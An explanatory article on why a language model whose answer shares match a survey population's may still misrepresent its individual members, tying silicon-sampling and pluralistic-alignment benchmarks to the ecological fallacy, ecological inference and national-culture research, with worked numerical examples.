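# Matching a group's opinion distribution versus faithfully representing its individual members

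## Surveys, simulated respondents and pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that respect lasting disagreement among people, instead of giving everyone the answer that most people prefer. Work on it mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To check whether a model reflects a population's disagreements, researchers usually ask it questions from opinion surveys and compare its answers with those of the human respondents.

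Political scientists and market researchers use much the same procedure, but they want a model to stand in for people who are expensive or difficult to interview. A simulated respondent is a set of survey answers that a model produces when told to answer as a described person, and a collection of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample. In both fields, somebody has to decide what counts as a good match between the model and the people.

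### The survey table

A survey's results fit into a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. Here is an invented one, for a town with four residents:

| | Car-free streets? | Higher parking charges? | More bus lanes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Resident 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Resident 3 | no | no | no |
| Resident 4 | no | no | no |
| Share saying yes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

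The column totals are opinion distributions (also called marginal distributions), the shares of the population that give each answer to one question. A row is an answer profile, one person's complete set of answers. Only the rows show that everyone in this town who wants car-free streets also wants the other two measures. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight profiles. The joint distribution gives the share of the population with each profile, so specifying it takes seven independent numbers, but the column totals supply only three.

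Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put the step from rows to totals into a formula. If F(h, q) is the answer that person h gives to question q, then the opinion distribution of a group H is

D_H(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q), summed over every person h in H.

The weights w_h add up to 1. They can be equal, or they can correct for kinds of people whom the survey reached too often or too rarely. The sum runs over people, so the result no longer contains any, and nobody can work back from D to F without further information. (Social scientists call the attempt to read individuals off group figures the ecological fallacy.)

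### How a language model answers a survey

The simplest way to measure a language model's opinions is to give it a question with lettered options and nothing else. The model assigns a probability to every next piece of text, so a researcher can take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", rescale them to add up to 1, and treat the result as the model's opinion distribution.

To get a group's answers from a model, researchers add a line of context to the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tried giving group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked models how someone from a named country would respond. In a test on the European Social Survey cited in *Answering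 the persona, not the person* (2026), adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and observed country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

A researcher can also describe one particular person, often from a real survey record, and repeat this for thousands of people. This produces a table with a row for each simulated person, but the answers within a row may not fit together. Most studies put each question to the model separately. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that, as a result, the answers to different questions are paired at random among simulated respondents who share a description. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, reviewed 75 preprints and found that 66 used small, separate prompts, in many cases to stop earlier questions from influencing later answers,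 although human respondents do remember their earlier answers.

Finally, the researcher can ask the model directly for the percentages instead of having it role-play respondents. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example of a question about trust in vaccines, for which the model returns four numbers such as 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. These numbers describe the group as a whole, with no individual answers from which they were totalled.

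The method used to get a group's answer shares from a model has a large effect on their accuracy. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods: the model's raw probabilities, a string of 30 sampled answers, and stated percentages. They scored each by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares (0 means identical, 1 means no overlap). GPT-4 averaged 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.550 on its raw probabilities. Spreading the answers evenly over the options, which requires no knowledge of the group, scores 0.363.

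They also ran a small check in which the prompt gave a biased coin's probability of heads and asked for a flip. The model's raw probabilities were still badly wrong, while its stated percentages and 30-flip strings were much closer. So when raw probabilities are far from a group's actual distribution, the reason may be the method of reading the model more than a lack of information about the group.

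Later studies mostly show the same pattern as Meister and colleagues' 2024 comparison. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to the human shares when they stated a distribution than when they were sampled one answer at a time, although models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to do better when sampled. For the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports distances from the human shares of 0.011 to 0.023 when models stated a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. These models were much worse at predicting individuals than at reproducing the group's spread of answers.

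### Where the two standards came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. GPT-3 learned largely from internet text, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. The researchers therefore took backstories from a representative survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES), and used GPT-3 only to supply the answer that goes with each one. The survey provides P(B), how common each backstory B is, and the model provides P(V|B), the probability of a vote V given that backstory. If the model gets P(V|B) right, the vote totals will also be right for any population whose mix of backstories is known.

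For three presidential elections they turned each respondent's record into a first-person backstory with items such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then recorded how probable GPT-3 made the Republican candidate as the ending of a sentence about whom the speaker had voted for. This gave them two results for each year:

| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Gap in points | Agreement with the matching respondent |
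|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 1.3 | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 4.5 | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 6.0 | 89% |

GPT-3's agreement with individuals improved from one election to the next, while its estimate of the overall vote share got worse. These results should be compared with some caution because the share is an average of GPT-3's probabilities, whereas the agreement figure first converts each probability into a vote, with 0.50 as the cutoff. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) gives a more direct example. When the model received 25% of each person's profile instead of 12.5%, its individual accuracy on an immigration question rose, but its total variation distance from the population also grew because it put too many people under "Quite good". On a media question, adding detail to profiles that were already fuller lowered individual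 accuracy and reduced the distance from the population.

The agreement figures from the voting study also vary widely with the strength of the respondent's partisanship. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but 59%, 62% and 53% for pure independents, where random guessing would get about 50%. Strong partisans' votes were easy to predict because the backstory included the person's party.

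In another of their studies, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and had it produce the twelfth. They then compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the simulated and human data, using Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. The average difference was only −0.026. For this study, they did not expect simulated answers to match individual respondents' answers exactly, and they did not evaluate whether they did. They were looking for what they call algorithmic fidelity, which refers to patterns of ideas and attitudes within sub-populations and, they wrote, does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. The first paper on silicon samples therefore already compares simulated and human data in three ways, by totals, by individual respondent and by associations between answers.

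Santurkar and colleagues compared models with groups rather than individuals. Their dataset, OpinionQA, consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answer shares of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Pew's files have a row for every respondent, but they combined these rows using the sum above before comparing them with a model. Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If every human chose "A great deal", a model that chose "A fair amount" would score higher than one that chose "Not at all". For each question, they divided the distance by the greatest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1 to get a score between 0 and 1. They then averaged the scores over all questions.

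"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The opinions of all 60 groups were closer to the general public's than any model's were. One model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling models to answer as a member of a group brought their answers modestly closer to that group's.

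Durmus and colleagues extended OpinionQA's comparison from US groups to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. They compared one Anthropic model's answers with these shares using a different measure, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, where higher again means closer. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of American respondents and 83.08% of Russian respondents chose it.

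Without further instruction, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages. Naming a country moved its answers towards that country's shares on average, but sometimes produced a caricature. Answering as a Russian, it rated sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, whereas about 31% of Russians do. Averaging over a country also hides the variation inside it, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

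Much research has since built on this work. Argyle's paper had more than 1,300 citations by the time of *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used benchmarks for matching distributions. Santurkar and colleagues had offered OpinionQA as a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) went further and used national opinion shares from GlobalOpinionQA as a training target. Its model first picks an opinion and then writes a response supporting it, and training pushes the proportions in which it picks opinions towards the country's own.

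*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries, without any individual records. Other researchers instead build "digital twins" of particular people from their earlier answers. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes this as a shift from aggregate to individual fidelity, and notes that matching distributions better can lower accuracy on single responses.

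### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three aims for a chatbot whose users disagree, and most later work uses its terms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the three aims with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for opinions the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If asked about car-free streets, the model would present the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are.

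**Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully follows a perspective it is given. For example, if it were told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would consistently answer with that priority.

Under **distributional pluralism**, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model would give the three answers in those proportions across many users, so one user in five would hear only the case for no change.

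Distributional pluralism is defined by how well a model matches a group's overall distribution of opinions. But the measures Sorensen and colleagues list for it include both distances between distributions and the accuracy measures from Argyle's voting study, which pair each simulated respondent with a real one. In steerable pluralism, the perspective the model follows may belong to a nation, a school of philosophy or a single user. Of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's classification of the literature, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. Wu and Bodhwani treat fitting a model to one user as a related but separate problem, and warn that success with individuals does not establish success with the population, or the reverse.

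A simulation can match a group's overall opinions without reproducing any member's set of answers. Suppose two of four residents support car-free streets, parking charges and bus lanes, and the other two oppose all three. Four simulated residents could also split evenly on each measure without any of them supporting all three or opposing all three. Conversely, a simulation can get 11 of the residents' 12 answers right and still put support for car-free streets at 75% when the true share is 50%.

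## The ecological fallacy, from census tables to language models

Sociologists in the early twentieth century faced this problem because they often had figures for districts or states but no records of individual people. When a behaviour was more common in districts with more of one kind of resident, they tended to conclude that those residents were responsible for it. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) checked this reasoning against the 1930 US census, which let him calculate correlations for both individuals and areas. He called the correlations for areas "ecological" because they describe people's surroundings.

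### Robinson's census figures

Among the roughly 97 million people aged ten and over in the census tables, 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was still weak across individuals, because most Black people could read and most illiterate people were white. When Robinson correlated the percentage of Black residents with the percentage of illiterate residents across regions, the correlation was close to the maximum of 1.

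He then did the same for immigrants. Of people born abroad, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, so the correlation across individuals was positive, but the correlation across states and regions was negative.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Across persons | Across 48 states | Across 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

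Someone with only the regional figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives, which is false.

The reason is that a correlation across regions uses only each region's totals. Take an invented region with 100 residents, of whom 20 are immigrants and 4 are illiterate. The letter *a* stands for the number of illiterate immigrants:

| | Immigrants | Natives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
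| Illiterate | *a* | 4 − *a* | 4 |
| Literate | 20 − *a* | 76 + *a* | 96 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Any whole number from 0 to 4 fits these totals. If *a* is 0, every immigrant can read and 5% of natives cannot. If *a* is 4, every native can read and 20% of immigrants cannot.

With a second region, the correlation across regions can have the opposite sign from the correlation among individuals. Suppose the second region has 5 immigrants and 10 illiterate people among its 100 residents, so it has fewer immigrants and more illiteracy than the first. Suppose also that immigrants make up 3 of the 4 illiterate people in the first region and 1 of the 10 in the second. Immigrants are then more likely than natives to be illiterate in both regions (15% against about 1% in the first, and 20% against about 9% in the second). The region with more immigrants still has less illiteracy overall because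 a smaller share of its natives are illiterate.

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation:

r_e = [r − r_w √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²)] / (η_X η_Y)

Here r_e is the correlation across regions, r the correlation across persons, and r_w the average correlation among persons within a region. The two η terms range from 0 to 1 and measure how unevenly each characteristic is spread over the regions. For r_e to equal r, r_w would have to be at least as strong as r, and Robinson thought the available evidence ruled this out. The regional correlation also depends on where the boundaries are. Merging the 48 states into nine regions raised the correlation for race from 0.773 to 0.946 for the same population.

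### What totals do establish

Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953 that totals still set limits on every cell of such a table. If R of N people have one characteristic and C have another, the number with both is at most the smaller of R and C, and at least R + C − N (or zero, if that is negative). So if 80 of 100 residents want more bus lanes and 70 want higher parking charges, between 50 and 70 must want both, with no assumptions needed about the residents.

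The limits are narrow for a group that makes up nearly the whole population, but often too wide to be useful for a small one. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) gives the example of a Pennsylvania precinct where 88% of voting-age residents were Hispanic and 19% of all voting-age residents voted. Turnout must have been between 7% and 21% among Hispanic residents, but could have been anything from 0% to 100% among the others.

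King saw how much can depend on such estimates when he was a consultant in a 1994 court case over Ohio's electoral districts. The court needed to know whether Black and white residents voted differently, but the ballot is secret. In one district, 55,054 of the 80,760 voting-age residents were Black, and the Democratic candidate received 19,896 votes. Anywhere from 0 to 19,896 of those votes could have come from Black residents.

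The standard way to get a single estimate came from Goodman, also in 1953. If X_i is the Black share of the voting-age population in precinct i, and T_i is turnout there, then

T_i = b_i X_i + w_i (1 − X_i),

where b_i is turnout among Black residents and w_i turnout among white residents. This is true by definition, but each precinct supplies one equation with two unknowns. Goodman's regression assumes that b and w are the same in every precinct, which leaves only two unknowns for the whole district. (A weaker version lets them vary, so long as they do not vary with the precinct's racial make-up.) The estimate can go badly wrong if, for example, white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods vote differently from white people elsewhere. In the Ohio case an expert witness used a version of this method and reported that 109.63% of Black voters in the district had chosen the Democrat. Of his 23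 estimates for various districts and years, 13 were above 100%.

King's own method starts from the limits, so it cannot produce impossible percentages. Each precinct's equation confines its pair of turnout rates to a line, and a statistical model then estimates where on the line the pair lies. In its basic form, the model assumes that the pairs from all precincts form a single bell-shaped cluster, cut off at 0 and 100%. It also assumes that the rates are unrelated to racial make-up and that precincts do not influence one another. King supplies checks and extensions for cases where these assumptions fail, but he accepts that no method will always be accurate, because the individual information is missing. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, a later study, allows a group's behaviour to vary linearly with the make-up of its area, and gives a range instead of a single number.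 It uses 8,430 two-by-two datasets whose true cell values are known.

All of these methods add an assumption about people's behaviour to get a narrower answer than the totals alone can support. Similarly, when a language model's answer shares match a group's, any conclusion about its simulated individuals needs either an assumption or a direct check.

### The inference from a model's answer shares

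Written out in full, the step from matching totals to representing people looks like this:

1. The model's answer shares match the group's.
2. A model whose answer shares match a group's represents that group.
3. To represent a group is to represent its members.
4. Therefore, the model represents the group's members.

The first premise is a matter of measurement and may well be true. The second and third can't both be true unless "represent" changes meaning between them. If representing a group means giving answers in the group's proportions, the second premise is true by definition, but the third is false because those proportions don't determine which people hold which combinations of views. If it means reproducing what the group's members think, the third premise is true, but the second is false because very different memberships can produce the same proportions.

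Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which the inference fails even for subgroups. A population consists of two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model reverses these figures, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Overall support for A is 50% in both the model and the population, so the total variation distance is 0, but within each group it is 0.6.

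This is not quite the mistake that Robinson described. He was concerned with correlations across many regions, while an evaluation of a model compares two sets of totals, one human and one simulated. The underlying reason is the same, though, because two tables with identical totals can have different cells. (The term also has another use in research on language models. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, apply it to training that ignores the connection between texts written by the same person.)

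### Whether benchmarks are used this way

The people who build distributional benchmarks can reply, with considerable justification, that they never claimed anything about individual members. Kumagae and Kaneko observe that the comparisons by Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues involve no individuals, and *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points to a similar disclaimer in one of Argyle and colleagues' studies.

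Whether the reply succeeds depends on how people use the result. A polling company that wants to know what percentage of a country supports a new tax needs only accurate totals from the model, so the simulated respondents don't have to resemble real ones.

But researchers also use matching shares to support broader claims. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) says that group alignment, which adapts a model to a demographic group, aims to make the model "faithfully" represent that group's opinions, values and preferences. It notes that existing evaluations measure only how well the opinions match. They miss other effects of the adaptation, such as changes in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model could therefore pass these evaluations for a group and still treat the group's members differently in ordinary conversation.

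Silicon samples raise a similar difficulty. People who commission surveys often want more than totals. They may want to know whether those who distrust parliament also oppose immigration, which requires accurate individual responses. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tested two models on the European Social Survey. The models recovered country averages moderately well and individual answers hardly at all. So the reply defends the designers of the benchmarks, but it does not justify citing a good score as evidence that a model can stand in for respondents.

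One possible remedy is to compare smaller groups, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does with models adapted to demographic subgroups. This would catch the swapped groups in Wu and Bodhwani's example, but it still compares totals, and people within a subgroup also disagree. Wu and Bodhwani add that narrower categories contain fewer respondents, which makes the human shares less certain. A survey may include many women and many people over 65, but very few women over 65 who belong to a particular religion.

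### How evaluating a model differs from reading a census

Robinson's sociologists used regional figures because they had nothing better, and the analysts in the Ohio case could not see how individuals voted. For language model evaluations, individual survey records usually exist, so researchers can compare a model with them directly to see whether it gets individuals right, without Goodman's or King's assumptions. Researchers who start from published national shares first have to go back to the original survey files.

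A researcher who gives a model thousands of personal descriptions can also inspect every response. She can count how many simulated residents want car-free streets but oppose bus lanes, or change one detail in a description and ask again, which nobody can do with the voters of Ohio. But this works only if the model has answered as each individual rather than giving percentages for the whole group.

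### From individuals to groups

The opposite inference, from individuals to groups, is also unreliable. Social scientists sometimes call it the atomistic fallacy. In Robinson's figures, immigrants were more likely to be illiterate, but regions with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619.

A language model that predicts most individuals correctly can still get the group's total wrong if its errors go in the same direction. Suppose 50 of 100 residents support car-free streets, and a model predicts 90 residents correctly. If it mistakes five supporters for opponents and five opponents for supporters, its estimate of total support is exactly right. If it instead mistakes ten opponents for supporters, it estimates support at 60%. Something like this may explain GPT-3's results for the 2020 election in Argyle's voting study, where it did well on individuals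 and badly on the total. Errors that cancel out can also make totals look good when individual predictions are poor, as Wang notes for country averages.

### Countries and their citizens

Cross-cultural psychologists have also long debated how countries relate to the individuals in them. The best-known measures come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who surveyed IBM employees in 40 countries and scored each country on a few dimensions of culture. *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (Hofstede, 2013) defines one of these, power distance, as the extent to which less powerful members of a country's institutions expect and accept that power is distributed unequally. Another is individualism, which is high where ties between people are loose and low where people belong from birth to close groups that protect them in return for loyalty.

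Although the scores come from individuals' questionnaires, they describe countries. The questions that make up a dimension correlate across national averages, but they need not correlate across people. Suppose 80% of people in one country say yes to each of two questions, and 20% do in another. The answers then correlate across the two countries, but within either country, a person's answer to one question may still be no guide to their answer to the other. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, found that the scales of both Hofstede and GLOBE, a later project of the same kind, correlate differently for nations than for individuals or organisations, and that researchers had often overlooked this despite warnings.

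Hofstede himself gave such a warning in a letter about a journal article that applied his dimensions to 216 people from the United States and India. The letter appears with replies in *Hofstede and Migliore* (2011). He called the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals" and said that the study, as a comparison of cultures, had a sample of two. Chudzikowski, Fink and Mayrhofer, who edited the issue, agreed that researchers should not mix the two levels but thought he had gone too far. They argued that children acquire their country's values while their personalities are forming, so some correlation among individuals is likely, and that the disputed study had found small ones. They also warned against applying national scores to organisations, professions or other groups within a country.

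*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) gives an example of that last mistake. Hofstede classified the United States as a "masculine" country, meaning one where society expects men to be assertive and women modest, and inferred that its industrial relations are aggressive. The article objects that this conclusion does not follow from a national score and is also factually wrong.

Prompting a language model to answer "as a Russian" can lead to the same error, because the prompt specifies only the person's country. Adding personal details does not necessarily help. In Wang's experiment, the models still relied on their associations with the country even when the prompt described the respondent's age, education, income and politics.

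## What it can mean for a model to match a group

A researcher who reports that a model "matches" a group may have compared average answers, the share of people giving each answer, those shares within subgroups, correlations between questions, combinations of answers across all questions, or the answers of particular people. A model can often do well on one of these comparisons and very badly on another.

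As before, F(h, q) is the answer person h gives to question q. F̂(h, q) is the answer a model gives to q when told to answer as h. X_q is the answer to q from a respondent picked at random, P is a share of all respondents, and P_g is a share within group g. The middle column of the table gives the quantity that must be the same for real and simulated respondents.

| Match on | What has to agree | Other matches this guarantees |
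|---|---|---|
| Item means | the average of X_q, for every question q | none |
| Opinion distributions | P(X_q = a), for every question q and answer a | item means |
| Subgroup distributions | P_g(X_q = a), for every group g | opinion distributions, item means |
| Correlations | the correlation of X_q with X_r, for every pair of questions | none |
| Joint distribution | P(X_1 = a_1, …, X_M = a_M), for every possible answer profile | correlations, opinion distributions, item means |
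| Each person's own answers | F̂(h, q) = F(h, q), for every person h and question q | all of the above |

The rows run roughly from least to most demanding. The order is only rough because some of these matches are independent of each other. For example, a model can get the subgroups right and the correlations wrong, or the reverse.

### Averages and opinion distributions

The item mean is the average human answer to one question. A model with the right opinion distribution must also have the right item mean, because the share of people giving each answer determines the average. On yes-or-no questions the reverse is also true, because the average of ones and zeros is the share saying yes.

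With more than two options the reverse fails. Suppose half the residents of a town answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, while every simulated resident answers 3. Both averages are 3, but no simulated resident gives an answer that any real resident gave, so the total variation distance is 1. (For questions whose options have no order, such as which party someone voted for, there is no meaningful average to compare.)

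Most published tests check only averages. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 77 papers that propose, use or test language models as stand-ins for people. In 52 of them, the researchers applied a model's predictions to data. By the review's criteria, 35 of these papers tested nothing more demanding than item means, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across multiple questions.

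No model matches a group's distribution exactly, so researchers report the distance between the two. A model can leave out an opinion entirely and still have a small distance. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical question with three answers, which 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose. A model that puts the shares at 70%, 30% and 0% has a total variation distance of only 0.1, although it never gives the third answer. They recommend checking separately for missing minority answers.

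### Subgroups

If a set of groups covers the whole population without overlapping, the population's opinion distribution is a weighted average of theirs:

P(X_q = a) = Σ w_g P_g(X_q = a), summed over every group g,

where w_g is the group's share of the population. A model that gets every group right, and combines them with the right weights, therefore gets the total right. But a correct total does not guarantee correct groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of the two reversed groups, the errors cancel completely:

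| | People favouring the option | Model's figure | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The distance within each group is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. If the model answers separately for each member, it gives at least 60% of each group's members an answer that isn't theirs, because correcting the group's shares would require changing at least that many answers.

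The errors cancel exactly only because the groups are the same size. If Group 1 made up 60% of the population, the true total would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, and the model's would be 44%. The overall distance would then be 0.12, enough to show that something was wrong, but much smaller than the error within each group.

The same example shows that a model can match the joint distribution without matching subgroups. With only one question, each answer profile is a single answer, so the model matches the joint distribution exactly but gets both groups badly wrong. Matching the joint distribution guarantees a match on subgroups only if each profile also includes the person's group, as if "Which group do you belong to?" were one of the questions.

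Small errors within groups can also hide large errors in the differences between them, a problem that Wu and Bodhwani raise for comparisons of countries. Suppose 50% of people in one country and 56% in another support a policy, and a model estimates 53% for both. The model is only three points off in each country, but it shows no difference between them.

### Correlations between questions

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* calls a match on opinion distributions "a low bar for success", because a model could get the support for two policies right and miss that people who support one tend to oppose the other. Shuffling real survey answers within each group, separately for each question, easily produces this failure. The share of each group giving each answer stays the same, but each row of the survey table now combines answers from different people, so any connection between one person's answers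 survives only by chance.

A simulation can also match the correlation between opinions while getting the level of support for each one wrong. Suppose half of the real respondents favour both of two policies and half oppose both, while 90% of simulated respondents favour both and 10% oppose both. In both groups, support for one policy perfectly predicts support for the other, so the correlation is 1, but the simulation overstates support for each policy by 40 points.

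*Beyond Marginal Distributions* also reports a case in which the better method depended on the kind of match. The study compared two ways of simulating how ten demographic groups would answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey. In one, the prompt told the language model phi-3 which group to answer for. The other used OpinionGPT, a model with extra training on Reddit posts for each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the human opinion distributions, while the prompted model did slightly better on correlations. Neither reproduced the human pattern of correlations well.

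The study calculated these correlations by averaging each group's answers to each question, then correlating the averages across the ten groups. They are ecological correlations, like Robinson's, and can differ greatly from correlations across individuals.

Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling answers within groups leaves this correlation score unchanged, because every group's averages stay the same. Shuffled human data therefore gets a perfect score of 1, even though the shuffle has broken up every real respondent's set of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko don't consider this a defect in a measure meant for comparing groups, but the score doesn't measure whether individual respondents combine their answers realistically. Any model with the right average for every item in every group gets a perfect score, so matching correlations in this sense is less demanding than matching subgroup distributions.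 The associations that Argyle and colleagues measured with Cramér's V were different, since they compared answers given by the same respondent.

Even correlations across people can miss a strong relationship. Suppose people at both ends of the political scale distrust television news and people in the middle trust it. The correlation between political position and trust can be zero, because trust rises over one half of the scale and falls over the other. A simulation in which trust is unrelated to political position would have the same correlation.

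### An example with even and odd numbers of yeses

Yes-or-no questions don't have that particular problem. For two such questions, the share saying yes to each and the correlation between them determine how many people give each of the four combinations of answers. But with three or more questions, a model can match every share and every correlation between pairs of questions and still have the wrong answer profiles.

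Suppose that real people always say yes to an even number of the three questions and simulated respondents always say yes to an odd number:

| Answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 | Real people | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| NNN | 25% | 0% |
| YYN | 25% | 0% |
| YNY | 25% | 0% |
| NYY | 25% | 0% |
| YNN | 0% | 25% |
| NYN | 0% | 25% |
| NNY | 0% | 25% |
| YYY | 0% | 25% |

Half of the real people say yes to question 1 (those with the profiles YYN and YNY), and so do half of the simulated respondents (YNN and YYY). The same is true of the other two questions. For questions 1 and 2 together, a quarter of each group gives each of the combinations YY, YN, NY and NN. The other pairs of questions split the same way, so every pair is uncorrelated in both groups. Yet none of the real people has a simulated profile, so the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is 1.

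For example, suppose question 1 is about stronger trade unions, question 2 is about more immigration, and question 3 is about whether the person voted for the governing party. Among real people who voted against the government, everyone supports both policies or opposes both. Among the government's voters, everyone supports exactly one. The simulation reverses these patterns, so that the government's voters support both policies or neither, and those who voted against it support exactly one. Its totals for each policy are correct, both overall and within each group of voters, but it is completely wrong about how people in each group combine the two issues.

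Real opinions would never be this tidy, but a simulation can make the same error to a lesser degree. If each profile with an even number of yeses makes up (1 + t)/8 of the population and each profile with an odd number makes up (1 − t)/8, every value of t from −1 to 1 produces the same 50% shares and the same zero correlations. The real people in the table have t = 1, the simulated respondents have t = −1, and respondents who flipped a coin for every answer would have t = 0. The total variation distance between any two of these populations is half the difference between their values of t, so the coin-flippers are at a distance of 0.5 from the real people.

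The three shares and three correlations supply only six of the seven numbers needed to specify the joint distribution, which leaves the seventh, t, free. The shortfall grows quickly with the length of the questionnaire. Ten questions have 10 shares and 45 correlations, or 55 numbers in total, but the joint distribution requires 1,023. A hundred questions give 5,050 numbers, and the joint distribution requires about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

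### Profile match and person match

Researchers who call a simulation faithful to individuals can mean two different things. They may mean profile match, where the simulated respondents have combinations of views that real members of the group hold, in about the right proportions. This is the same as matching the joint distribution. Or they may mean person match, where the respondent simulated from Anna's description answers as Anna does. Kumagae and Kaneko are interested in profile match, and write that a synthetic population should resemble the human respondents as a population without copying them. Ahn and colleagues call person match "individual fidelity".

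The difference is easiest to see by shuffling answers in two ways. Take the invented town from earlier, where two residents support all three traffic measures and two oppose them all. One simulation gives the residents each other's complete profiles. The other shuffles the answers to each question separately, with one possible result shown here:

| Resident | Real answers | Complete profiles exchanged | Each question shuffled separately |
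|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | YYY | NNN | YYN |
| Ben | YYY | NNN | YNY |
| Clara | NNN | YYY | NYN |
| David | NNN | YYY | NNY |

All three columns have 50% support for every measure. When the residents swap complete profiles, the joint distribution stays exactly right, but all twelve individual answers are wrong. A planner could use this simulation to find out how many residents want all three measures, but an assistant that used it to predict Anna's views would be wrong on every measure.

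Shuffling each question separately happens to give every resident two correct answers out of three, so 8 of the 12 answers are right, more than in the other simulation. But none of the simulated residents has a real resident's profile, and the planner would wrongly conclude that nobody wants all three measures. Complete person match guarantees profile match, but this example shows that partial person match does not.

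Ahn and colleagues used the shuffling argument to define their levels of fidelity. If a researcher shuffles a model's predictions for one question among the participants, the average and the distribution stay the same, but each prediction now belongs to the wrong person. They also tried a reassignment on real data from a set of 18 studies, in which GPT-4.1 had predicted participants' answers from their earlier survey responses. To exclude accuracy that came only from predicting the typical answer, they subtracted the item mean from both the real answers and the predictions. They then calculated the squared correlation between the remainders, which would be 100% for perfect predictions.

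The result was 4.44%. When the researchers randomly gave each participant the predictions made for someone else in the same study, the result never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 reassignments. The model's predictions therefore contained some information specific to each participant, though not much. Comparing opinion distributions could not have detected the reassignment, because each study still contained exactly the same predictions.

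### When nearly everyone is unique

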